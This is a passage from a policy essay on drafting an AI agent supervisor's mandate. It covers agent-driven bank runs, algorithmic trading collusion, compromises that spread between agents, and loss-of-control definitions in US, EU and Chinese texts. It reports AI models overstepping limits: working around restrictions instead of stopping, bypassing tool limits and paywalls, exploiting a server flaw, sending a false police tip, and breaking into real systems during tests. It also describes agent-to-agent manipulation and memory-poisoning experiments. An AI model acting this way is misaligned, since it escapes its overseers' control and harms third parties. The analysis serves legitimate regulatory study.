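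A limit on amounts would be more reliable. If each agent could move only £1,000 a day, the 300,000 agents would withdraw £300 million on the first day instead of £3 billion. Someone buying a house would need another way to pay, and customers who expected the limit to tighten might leave early. Even so, the bank would have days rather than minutes to respond.

Central banks can also adjust their own tools. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that banks may have to hold more cash or assets they can sell quickly, and that central banks may have to lend faster and to more kinds of institution. They say central banks might also use AI to run their lending at intervals too short for people to manage. The timing is uncertain. As of June, according to Breeden, consumers mainly used agents for recommendations and still made the payments themselves.

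### High profits without an agreement

Trading algorithms may also learn to avoid competing with one another. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies traders with private information about an asset. Such traders have a reason to hold back, because large orders reveal the information and move the price. If several traders have the same information, competition normally pushes each to trade more aggressively before the others do.

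In their simulations, Dou and colleagues replaced these traders with algorithms that learn by trial and error. The economist Hao Yang, who discussed the paper at a workshop (Yang, 2025, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*), identifies the method as Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running score for each action in each situation and comes to favour those with the highest scores. The algorithms ended up with profits above the competitive level, even though they never communicated and nobody told them to cooperate.

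Knowledge at Wharton describes two ways this happened. In the first, the algorithms learned to punish any rival that traded too aggressively, which made holding back worthwhile for everyone. In the second, they needed no strategy because they shared a learning bias. An algorithm that loses money on a bold trade through bad luck may stop making bold trades and never discover that they are usually profitable. If all its rivals learn the same lesson, they all hold back and profit from it.

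In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because the Wharton paper itself rules out any agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair point about blame, and it matters in competition law, which generally looks for an agreement. It matters less to the investors on the other side of the trades, because they lose the same amount with or without an agreement.

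A better reason to keep collusion out of a stability mandate is that it usually does harm slowly. Dou and colleagues found weaker competition and less informative prices, which are harmful but not a shock. *Top Fed official says AI's short-term potential is overhyped* (Fitzgerald, 2025), however, quotes Barr's warning that profit-seeking agents might converge on "co-ordinated market manipulation" and so feed bubbles and crashes. The simulations by Dou and colleagues are not evidence of that. They also used simple learning programs, and agents built on language models may behave differently, although some of those have divided up simulated markets without being told to. A legislature that wants to stop quiet overcharging would do better to amend competition law so that it no longer depends on proof of an agreement.

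### Should an agent supervisor cover economic shocks?

The first argument for including economic shocks in the mandate is that the main AI developers are beyond financial supervisors' reach, as Cecchetti and colleagues point out. They add that a failure in an AI system running a power grid or telecoms network could quickly become a financial crisis by paralysing payments.

The hypothetical bank run shows a narrower gap in regulators' powers. Britain can designate a company as a critical third party because of the services it provides to financial firms. An agent that moves a customer's savings works for the customer, so its developer may provide no services to any bank. Regulators could tell the bank to slow its transfers, but they might have no power to make the developer correct the rule that triggered 300,000 agents at once.

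Some shocks would barely affect the financial system. Suppose the 10,000 shops from the earlier example, whose agents order their stock, each normally buy 100 cases of baby milk a week. On news of a port closure, every agent orders 200. Suppliers deliver 1.2 million cases, 20% more than usual, and fill orders on a first come, first served basis. The first 6,000 shops get everything they asked for and the other 4,000 get nothing, although there is more milk than in a normal week. No agent has malfunctioned and nobody has colluded. The banks are fine, so a central bank has no reason to intervene. A supervisor for agents could order a temporary cap on purchases, much as an exchange halts trading.

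The case for an agent supervisor is much weaker within finance, because a second supervisor could make matters worse. In a falling market, an agent supervisor might want to halt trading agents because they were all selling, while the central bank wanted to keep buyers in the market. In simulations by Ross and colleagues, the same agents stabilized or destabilized prices depending on whether their information was accurate. A supervisor would have to judge quickly which was happening, and a financial authority is more likely to know what the shares are worth.

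Cecchetti and colleagues also conclude that existing tools are "likely sufficient" for finance once authorities recalibrate them, for example by applying circuit breakers more widely. But they extrapolate from developments up to autumn 2025, and they concede elsewhere that model uniformity and dependence on a few AI providers may require fundamental changes beyond the current framework for banks. Those gaps are a reason to give financial authorities better information about models, which an agent supervisor could supply without taking over their job.

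The other difficulty is that "economic shock" has no clear limit. Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) reports that central bankers at their 2026 annual meeting in Portugal discussed AI's effects on labour markets, bank lending, security and power demand, and it ties these effects to their mandate for financial stability. A slide by Gambacorta, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, traces one possible chain from massive job losses to loan defaults and financial instability. The chain is plausible, but a supervisor that intervened at its first step could justify stopping an accounting agent just for working well enough to replace accountants.

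Cook gives a real example in which investors began demanding higher interest on risky technology companies' bonds after a large AI company introduced products aimed at the software industry. This was a kind of economic shock, and AI caused it through competition. An agent supervisor with a duty to prevent economic shocks could have felt obliged to delay the products, and the established software companies would have asked it to.

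A narrower clause could avoid most of this: "The supervisor shall protect the supply of essential goods and services outside the financial system against sudden and severe disruption that arises because AI agents act alike or react to one another. Job losses, falls in the value of companies and the ordinary effects of competition do not in themselves count as disruption." This would cover the baby milk shortage, if it was severe enough, but not the software companies' troubles.

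This wording leaves bank runs and market crashes to the financial authorities, so the statute would also need to require the agent supervisor to assist them. If agents started withdrawing deposits from a bank en masse, the central bank would decide whether the outflow threatened stability. At the central bank's request, the supervisor would then order the agents' developer to slow or stop the transfers. The two bodies would have to agree on this procedure beforehand, because a run could be over in minutes.

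## Security failures that spread between agents

In a security cascade, an attacker uses one compromised AI agent to reach the next. Drafters can borrow plenty of wording from cyber law, which has dealt with spreading attacks for decades, but much of it assumes that somebody broke into a computer. An agent can do serious damage without a break-in if another agent asks it to.

The simplest way for a security failure to spread is through a message containing an instruction that the receiving agent wrongly obeys. A failure can also spread through a tool, password or set of files that agents share, if one of them corrupts it. An attacker may also tamper with software that many agents install, so that a single update reaches them all without any agent contacting another. Hackers did this to ordinary software in 2020, when they hid malicious code in an update from the company SolarWinds. About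 18,000 organisations downloaded it, and the White House later said the hackers had gone on to compromise about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

### How far a compromise spreads

The reproduction number, R, is a measure from epidemiology. Here it is the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises. The first agent compromises R others on average, those compromise R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first agent, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). That is 2 agents when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99, so a small increase in R does far more harm when R is already close to 1.

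Above 1, the sum has no limit, and an outbreak stops only when it runs short of new agents to affect. Nagaraj and Lee apply this threshold to a large fleet whose members are connected at random. In their model, R is an agent's average number of contacts multiplied by the chance that a compromise passes to each one. Once R exceeds 1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a share S of the fleet, where

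S = 1 − e^(−R × S)

The last term is the chance that an agent escapes because no compromised contact passes anything on to it. In this model, S is also the chance that an outbreak starting from one random agent takes hold at all. For a fleet of 10,000, the formulas give these results:

| R | Outbreak starting from one agent |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 agents on average |
| 0.9 | 10 agents on average |
| 1.2 | 31% chance of reaching about 3,100 agents; otherwise it soon dies out |
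| 2 | 80% chance of reaching about 8,000 agents; otherwise it soon dies out |

Assuming that agents connect at random can make a real network look safer than it is. Suppose 9,900 agents have 2 contacts each, 100 busy agents have 200 each, and a compromise passes along one link in ten. Half of all links lead to a busy agent, which would pass the compromise to about 20 others, so R, averaged over the agents an outbreak reaches, is about 10. A supervisor who measured only the average number of contacts, which is about 4, would estimate R at 0.4 and think the fleet was safe.

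### Persuasion counts too

Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical spread, through things like shared passwords and tools, from spread through messages. In a message-based failure, a compromised agent presents a harmful request as if somebody had authorised it. The receiving agent has no technical fault and uses only the permissions its owner gave it.

In their example, each compromised agent affects 0.8 others by technical means and 0.4 by messages. Either route would be safe on its own, but if the two add up, R is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach nearly a third of the fleet. A security team that checked only the technical route would expect outbreaks of 5 agents on average.

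Adding them assumes that an agent persuaded to do harm can spread the compromise by both routes. If the agent can only pass on the message, the fleet stays below the threshold, and an outbreak that starts with a technical compromise reaches about 8 agents on average. Nagaraj and Lee think agents that share a workspace usually spread the compromise by both routes, because the harmful action is often writing something other agents will read, but they have no data on this. Still, a supervisor that used the sum would get its warning early.

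The two routes also need different defences. Using separate networks and passwords reduces technical spread. Reducing spread by persuasion requires agents that can tell their owner's instructions from text that came from another agent, and a request from another agent must not carry the owner's authority. Companies can also restrict which agents may write to which.

Dividing a fleet into isolated groups helps against both routes, provided the barriers also stop messages. With R at 2, splitting 10,000 agents into ten groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one place to about 800 agents instead of 8,000. But an attacker who could start an outbreak in every group would still reach about 8,000. Nagaraj and Lee therefore treat the limit as most reliable for accidents, which usually begin in one place.

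### An experiment with a million agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of spread in simulated populations of agents that all ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that handles text and images. In each round, the agents met in random pairs, and one asked a question while the other answered. The researchers planted one harmful item in a single agent's memory and did not intervene again. In a simulation with a million agents, almost all of them carried the item and behaved harmfully after about 30 rounds.

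The researchers also worked out when a defence would stop the spread. In their model, only the agent asking the question can pass the item on, so a carrier can transmit it in half of its rounds. Each attempt succeeds with probability β. A carrier recovers in any round with probability γ, so it stays a carrier for 1/γ rounds on average, and R is β/(2γ). If transmission is nearly certain, a defence has to clean up half of all carriers in every round to bring R down to 1. Cleaning up a tenth of them would leave R at 5.

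This population was about as vulnerable as possible. Every agent was a copy of the same model, so what worked on one worked on all, and random pairing kept exposing new agents to the item. Real agents use different models and often deal with the same few partners. Today's models are also far more capable than LLaVA-1.5, though that doesn't by itself make them harder to deceive. The experiment is good evidence that an outbreak can cross a whole population without further action by the attacker, but it doesn't establish the value of R for any agents now in use.

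### The Financial Stability Board's warning

Officials have so far worried more about attackers using AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. The main point of an August letter from its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, is that frontier AI may materially change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and so undermine confidence across the system (FSB, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, 2026). In its press release, the FSB (2026) called cyber risk the most immediate concern about these models.

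The letter also addressed how an attack on one company could affect many others. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Bailey's concern about "highly concentrated third-party service providers". Bailey wanted firms and their suppliers to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", that is, to rebuild them on empty machines. He also wanted them to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", in a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

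Bailey asked governments to support the safe release and deployment of models, but Seers reported from the letter that many countries have no system for managing deployment. Bailey wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). The Board promised only to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". Its mandate is financial stability and its job is to coordinate, so it can't decide when a company may release a model.

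The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, says that frontier AI may uncover many more software flaws. Firms and suppliers would then have to install and check repairs much faster, and their mistakes could disrupt interconnected systems even if no attacker used the flaws. A supervisor that demanded instant repairs could increase this risk. In November, the Bank also described open-weight models, whose safeguards are easier to remove, as a growing help to attackers.

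### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's report on Binance's own investigation, the hackers had prepared for months, partly by holding fake job interviews, and had hijacked an AI tool.

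People disagree about how much the AI mattered. In the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element was the AI tool, which belonged to Binance, and that the hackers needed no AI for the other steps. If he is right, the theft is weak evidence for Bailey's warning about what AI lets attackers do, but better evidence that an agent with valuable permissions is dangerous when the wrong person can give it orders.

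The size of the theft is a little misleading when deciding what a stability mandate should cover. According to these accounts, the hackers took over one company's tool, and the compromise did not spread from agent to agent. A clause covering every cyber loss above a billion dollars would include Binance, but a clause about cascades would not. The narrower clause seems right to me as a matter of drafting, since financial regulators and the police already have reason to investigate a robbery of this kind.

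### How cyber law names system-wide harm

Several legal and official texts offer possible wording for a stability mandate. The EU's NIS2 directive (2022) sets cyber security duties for companies in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Systemic cyber risk* (2020) analyses when a cyber incident could destabilise the financial system, and in 2021 the Board recommended a framework for authorities to coordinate their responses. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a list of 55 "national critical functions" in 2019, and Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is another possible source.

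| | Harm | Threshold | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 | Disruption or financial loss at a company, or damage to others | "Severe" disruption or "considerable" damage, actual or possible | Companies manage their risks, give warning within 24 hours and report within 72 |
| EU: Systemic Risk Board | A cyber incident that destabilises the financial system | Confidence so weak that important firms stop lending | Authorities share information and coordinate |
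| US: national critical functions | "Disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" of a vital function | A "debilitating effect" on security, the economy, or public health or safety | None for companies; the list guides official planning |
| US: 2022 Act | Damage to data, systems or services | A "substantial" incident, as defined by rule | Companies report incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 |
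| UK: 2026 Bill | Harm to computer systems behind essential activities | A "significant" incident, with details left to later rules | Companies notify within 24 hours and report within 72; some must warn customers |

All the reporting duties and most of the thresholds apply to single companies. NIS2 also has a wider category, the "large-scale" incident, which either exceeds one member state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two. An agent statute could borrow the first half of that test, because it depends only on whether responders can cope and needs no forecast of losses. NIS2 also covers some small companies if a disruption of their service "could induce a significant systemic risk", but it doesn't define the term.

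The Systemic Risk Board comes closest to describing a cascade. It says an incident becomes systemic when a technical failure turns into a loss of trust, and banks that can still lend no longer want to. Its coordination framework, which the EU's three financial supervisory authorities began setting up in 2024, addresses the danger that national authorities will each see part of a crisis and react in ways that make it worse. It is the only one of the five arrangements designed mainly to combine these partial views, and it covers only finance.

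The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is still changing. According to its long title, published by UK Parliament, it aims to protect systems "used or relied on in connection with the carrying on of essential activities". Travers Smith's briefing *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes it as narrower and less prescriptive than NIS2, though it does bring data centres into scope. MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) reports that the government plans to consult on the technical thresholds and introduce the duties in stages.

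In February, ministers refused to name AI in the Bill's reporting rules, arguing that the Bill was "technology-agnostic" and that naming one source of risk would give it undue priority (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). By October, the government had partly moved away from that position. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the minister for AI announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and promised to consider how the Bill could protect essential services from emerging threats (Narayan, 2026). Ministers then proposed a clause on AI companies. Smith (2026) objected in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

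The Bill is not yet law. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

### Harm without a break-in

Suppose an attacker tricks a supplier's agent into asking a hospital's purchasing agent to send future payments to a new bank account. The purchasing agent has permission to change account details, so it makes the change. The hospital loses money and may soon run short of supplies, even though nobody has broken into its systems.

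American law may not count this as an incident at the hospital. Its definition covers events that endanger information or a computer system "without lawful authority", and the purchasing agent had authority. A lawyer could argue that the attacker had none, but the hospital would have to resolve that question before it knew whether to report. NIS2 fits better because its definition of an incident includes any damage to the authenticity or integrity of data, regardless of cause. The American list of critical functions is broader still, since "dysfunction" could cover a purchasing department that keeps operating but pays the wrong people.

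Simply dropping intrusion from the definition would make it too wide, because it would also cover ordinary fraud and clerical errors. A cascade differs from these because the harm passes from agent to agent. A clause could therefore protect critical functions "against harmful actions that spread between AI agents with different owners, whether or not anyone gains unauthorised access". The police would still handle a fraudulent request that robs a single hospital, but the supervisor would step in if hundreds of suppliers' agents passed the request on.

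### When every victim sees a small loss

Those hundreds of requests might never reach the supervisor, because reporting thresholds apply to each company separately. If 5,000 shops each lost €300, the total would be €1.5 million, but no single loss would be large enough to report. A 2024 EU regulation partly addresses this for cloud companies and some other digital providers. It treats repeated small incidents as one significant incident if they have the same apparent cause, happen within six months and together cost the provider more than €500,000 or 5% of its yearly turnover, whichever is lower.

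That rule adds up one company's losses over time, but a rule for agents would need to add up losses across companies. The American Act of 2022 usefully includes "a group of related cyber incidents" in its definition of a "significant" incident. But an official can only group incidents that are reported, so an agent supervisor would need brief reports of small incidents as well as full reports of large ones. SolarWinds is a mildly encouraging precedent. The security company FireEye investigated a theft of its own tools, traced it to the SolarWinds update and alerted the other victims, though most shops couldn't do the same.

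The British Bill's duty to warn customers could work well for agents. Under the Bill, after filing its full report, a provider would have to identify the customers an incident had probably harmed and tell them what they need to know. The equivalent for agents would resemble contact tracing, with the owner of a compromised agent telling the owners of every agent it had dealt with. Owners would have to keep records of their agents' contacts, which the supervisor could also use to estimate R.

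However, warnings would arrive too late to stop a fast outbreak. The Bill allows 72 hours for the full report, while the outbreak in the experiment would have spread through the population in half an hour at one round a minute. Owners would have to agree in advance on when their agents stop accepting messages from a suspect source. They would also need a way to check that a warning is real, because attackers could exploit an agent that obeyed every urgent warning. Business Quarter notes that genuine warnings can look like fraud because they ask people to change passwords or review their accounts.

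## Loss of human control as a harm named in law

Legislators and researchers use "loss of control" for at least three problems. An AI system may resist attempts to stop it. Many agents may together do something that nobody directs and nobody can halt. Or people may gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mention loss of control, but those laws were written for a single company losing control of its model. An agent supervisor would also have to deal with agents that obey their owners but still become uncontrollable as a group.

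### What the phrase can mean

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is concerned mainly with runaway systems. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, the report considers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. This could happen if they became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. The definition is strict because it requires that no one control the system. If a thief takes over a company's agent, the thief controls it, so the theft is a security failure rather than a loss of control in this sense.

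The 2026 report finds that experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. In the 2025 edition, some experts considered loss of control within the next several years implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition came out in February, before OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. That incident makes the early steps of such a scenario more plausible, though escaping a test environment is still far short of becoming impossible to switch off.

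When many agents interact, each owner can have full control of their own agent while nobody controls the combined result. In the earlier example, the agents of 10,000 shops all double their orders of baby milk. Every shopkeeper can switch off the agent, but a shopkeeper who does so alone will have empty shelves, so nobody does. A legal definition can't rest only on the fact that nobody directs the outcome, because nobody directs an ordinary market either. The lack of control becomes a problem when the outcome is seriously harmful and no person or authority can stop it in time.

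*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that can happen without a runaway system or a sudden event. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work. A government funded by workers' taxes, for example, has a reason to listen to workers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

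If AI does most of the work, companies and states depend less on people. Companies that keep close human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and a state that taxes AI profits needs its citizens less. Losing control in one area makes it harder to resist losing it in another, for example when companies use their new wealth to influence politics. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but direct less and less of the economy, from one in which people can't afford land, energy or food. The milder outcome could look like an economic boom. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

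*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people steadily lose power. That assumption is questionable because AI needs power stations, chip factories and investors, and a society where most people had lost their income might not keep providing them. Voters might also rebel while they still could. Neither point rules the scenario out, but both suggest that "gradual" disempowerment may be less smooth than the name implies.

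The earlier example of a hospital outage can show how this happens on a small scale. The hospital's staff could read 100 test results an hour by hand, and 80 an hour were urgent. Suppose a fifth of the trained staff leave each year and the hospital doesn't replace them because it has agents for the job. The staff can read 80 results an hour after one year and 64 after two. During the second year, the hospital can no longer read all its urgent results without the agents. No agent has misbehaved, and the managers may never have decided to depend on them.

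*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk because it does not come from a single agent or defining event. A statute that applies only when there is an "incident" will therefore not cover it, however low the threshold for an incident is.

### What six legal and official texts name

The table compares the three state laws with the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a bill in the US Senate and China's official safety framework.

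| | What it names | Must damage have occurred? | Does it cover many agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Events, such as a loss of control that injures someone | Usually, before a company has to report | Only as one developer's models |
| EU Code of Practice | A state of affairs: people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | No | One provider's model, but its tendency to collude or clash with others is relevant |
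| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Events: a system departs from its instructions, rules or intended scope | No | One developer's system |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Mainly future capabilities, such as self-copying and seizing power | No | AI in general, with no rule for groups of agents |

#### California

SB 53, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier models, which are broadly capable models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The law's two main definitions serve different purposes.

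A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident". In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
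- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition therefore treats evading control as one way a model could cause mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, not as a harm in itself. It covers the risk of these outcomes, so they need not have happened yet. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for dealing with such risks. The plan must cover how they will recognise dangerous capabilities and manage the risk that a model used internally evades the company's oversight.

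The other definition, "critical safety incident", determines what developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering the incident. It covers stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if someone dies or is hurt as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The law does not define loss of control.

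The remaining kind of incident is the only one that requires no injury or damage. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Together, these rules leave a gap that covers even a very clear case of lost control. When a model copies itself onto computers that its developer can't reach, the developer need not report the escape if nobody gets hurt and the model didn't deceive the developer.

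California's legislators set a high threshold to track the most serious risks and spare smaller companies. According to the law's findings, models behind the frontier may need further legislation. The whistleblower part of the law is already broader. In the version on FindLaw, it uses a similar definition of catastrophic risk but refers to "foundation" models, without the 10^26 threshold. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore have protection for raising a danger in an older model, even if the company has no duty to report incidents involving that model.

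#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally defined a "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while California's SB 53 uses 50 deaths (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The legislature then amended the Act, and lawyers now disagree slightly over how close it is to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two laws share one definition of catastrophic risk. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes an extra condition, that the model must evade control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

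If Wiley's quotation belongs in that definition, the definition is circular, because a catastrophic risk would depend on an increase in catastrophic risk. The words make more sense in the definition of an incident, where California put them. A court could probably work out what the legislature meant, but a drafter who copies the clause should check where the condition goes.

New York requires faster reports. According to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a reference article on the law, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The article also lists loss of control causing death or injury among the reportable incidents. New York put the office that will enforce the Act in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. This could help if the state ever wants to examine how different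 companies' agents affect one another, but the Act's definitions don't require the office to do so.

Illinois passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two, though the firm's summary does include fraud among the things a model might do without supervision. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* shows that the bill also repeated California's wording on loss of control and on deceiving the developer.

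Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had criticized California for having no systematic way to verify compliance and relying on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An auditor can check whether a company follows its plan, but auditing companies one at a time would still miss what different companies' agents do together.

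#### Europe, Congress and China

The EU's Code of Practice lists loss of control as one of its four specified systemic risks, and its definition comes closest to the ordinary meaning of the words. The risk is that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code mentions possible causes such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals, but the harm is the lost ability, whatever caused it. A provider can assess the risk before anyone is hurt, but reporting depends on "serious incidents", which mostly involve actual harm or a serious breach of security.

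The Code also directs providers to consider whether a model tends to collude with other AI systems or coordinate badly with them. This is the closest any of the six texts comes to addressing a population of agents. A provider can test how its own model behaves among others, but it has no duty to find out what happens when ten providers' models interact in the same market.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took a much wider approach in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced AI systems and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying one without taking part in the testing. The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" covers a system that acts against its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, goes beyond its intended scope or undermines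 attempts to oversee it or shut it down, whether or not any damage results. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, is guidance, not a statute. The original version listed the risk that future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The revision made preventing loss of control one of its principles, and it grades risks partly by how widely people use a system. This criterion is useful for agents because it doesn't depend on how advanced each one is. But the framework has no threshold at which a supervisor must act.

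None of these texts would clearly cover the shops' agents. The American state laws might apply to a disaster involving several companies' models, because a developer's model only has to "materially contribute" to the damage. But the damage must come from a single incident in which a model does one of the three listed things, and agents that order too much baby milk for their owners do none of them.

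### Testing the wording on a real case

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on what its Claude models had done on real websites and servers during tests and internal use. The report groups the actions by outcome: Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms it should not have, reached data behind a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

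In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the site's spam and that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days later. They criticised the company for the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

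Under California's wording, none of this appears to be a critical safety incident. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The false tip might have deceived the police, but the law covers a model that deceives its developer. The cases in which Claude got around limits on its own tool come closer to qualifying, because those limits applied to the model itself, but they would count only if Claude had used deception against Anthropic and the result showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Getting past a website's paywall is further from qualifying, because the paywall belonged to neither Claude's developer nor its user.

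The computing threshold may exclude the false tip anyway, even though the tip would have been the same had a larger model sent it to the police. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, and Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models.

The New York and Illinois laws would probably lead to the same result once they take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law's mention of fraud doesn't change much, because a false tip that brings no gain and deprives nobody of property is hard to call fraud, and it would still cause far less damage than the law requires.

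Under the EU Code, the cases would matter as evidence, because a provider that has to assess whether people can reliably direct its model could hardly ignore that the model keeps going after it meets a restriction. Most of the cases in Anthropic's report would probably not be serious incidents, though using a software flaw to run commands on a server might raise the question of a security breach. Under the Chinese framework, such behaviour would be a warning sign at most, because the framework has no test for individual cases.

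The Hawley-Blumenthal definition would cover nearly all of these cases. Fortune quotes Anthropic as explaining that most were "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Where the restriction came from Claude's instructions or operators, working around it is a loss-of-control scenario under the bill, even if the consequence was that a form ended up in a spam folder.

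More serious incidents earlier in the year lead to a similar split. Between April and July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cyber security tests, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automated entry in an incident database. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)). In its later assessment, Anthropic said that each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which kept to the assigned exercise and never tried to conceal its actions. When the company changed one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, its Claude Mythos 5 model still attacked it.

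These incidents look much more like the cyberattacks that California's law describes. But without mass casualties, a billion dollars in damage or deception of the developer, they would still not count as critical safety incidents. A model that breaks into the wrong company's computers can fall outside the reporting rule because it does so openly. The OECD database, which can include incidents without deaths or billion-dollar losses, lists the case because an AI system's malfunction led directly to unauthorised access.

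Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this. It also briefed the White House and notified the agencies, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. However, a supervisor can't rely on every developer to volunteer such information. From January, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the current definition, that report could be nearly empty after a year in which models from two leading companies broke into other people's systems.

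### Three objections and how far the answers go

#### Nobody can prove it

If a statute defines loss of control as people being unable to stop an agent, a supervisor might have to prove that they "could not" stop it when nobody had tried. Definitions that depend on a system's goals are worse, because a court would have to decide whether an agent was pursuing a goal of its own or had misunderstood its instructions. Researchers haven't settled how to assess the risk either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a separate research priority.

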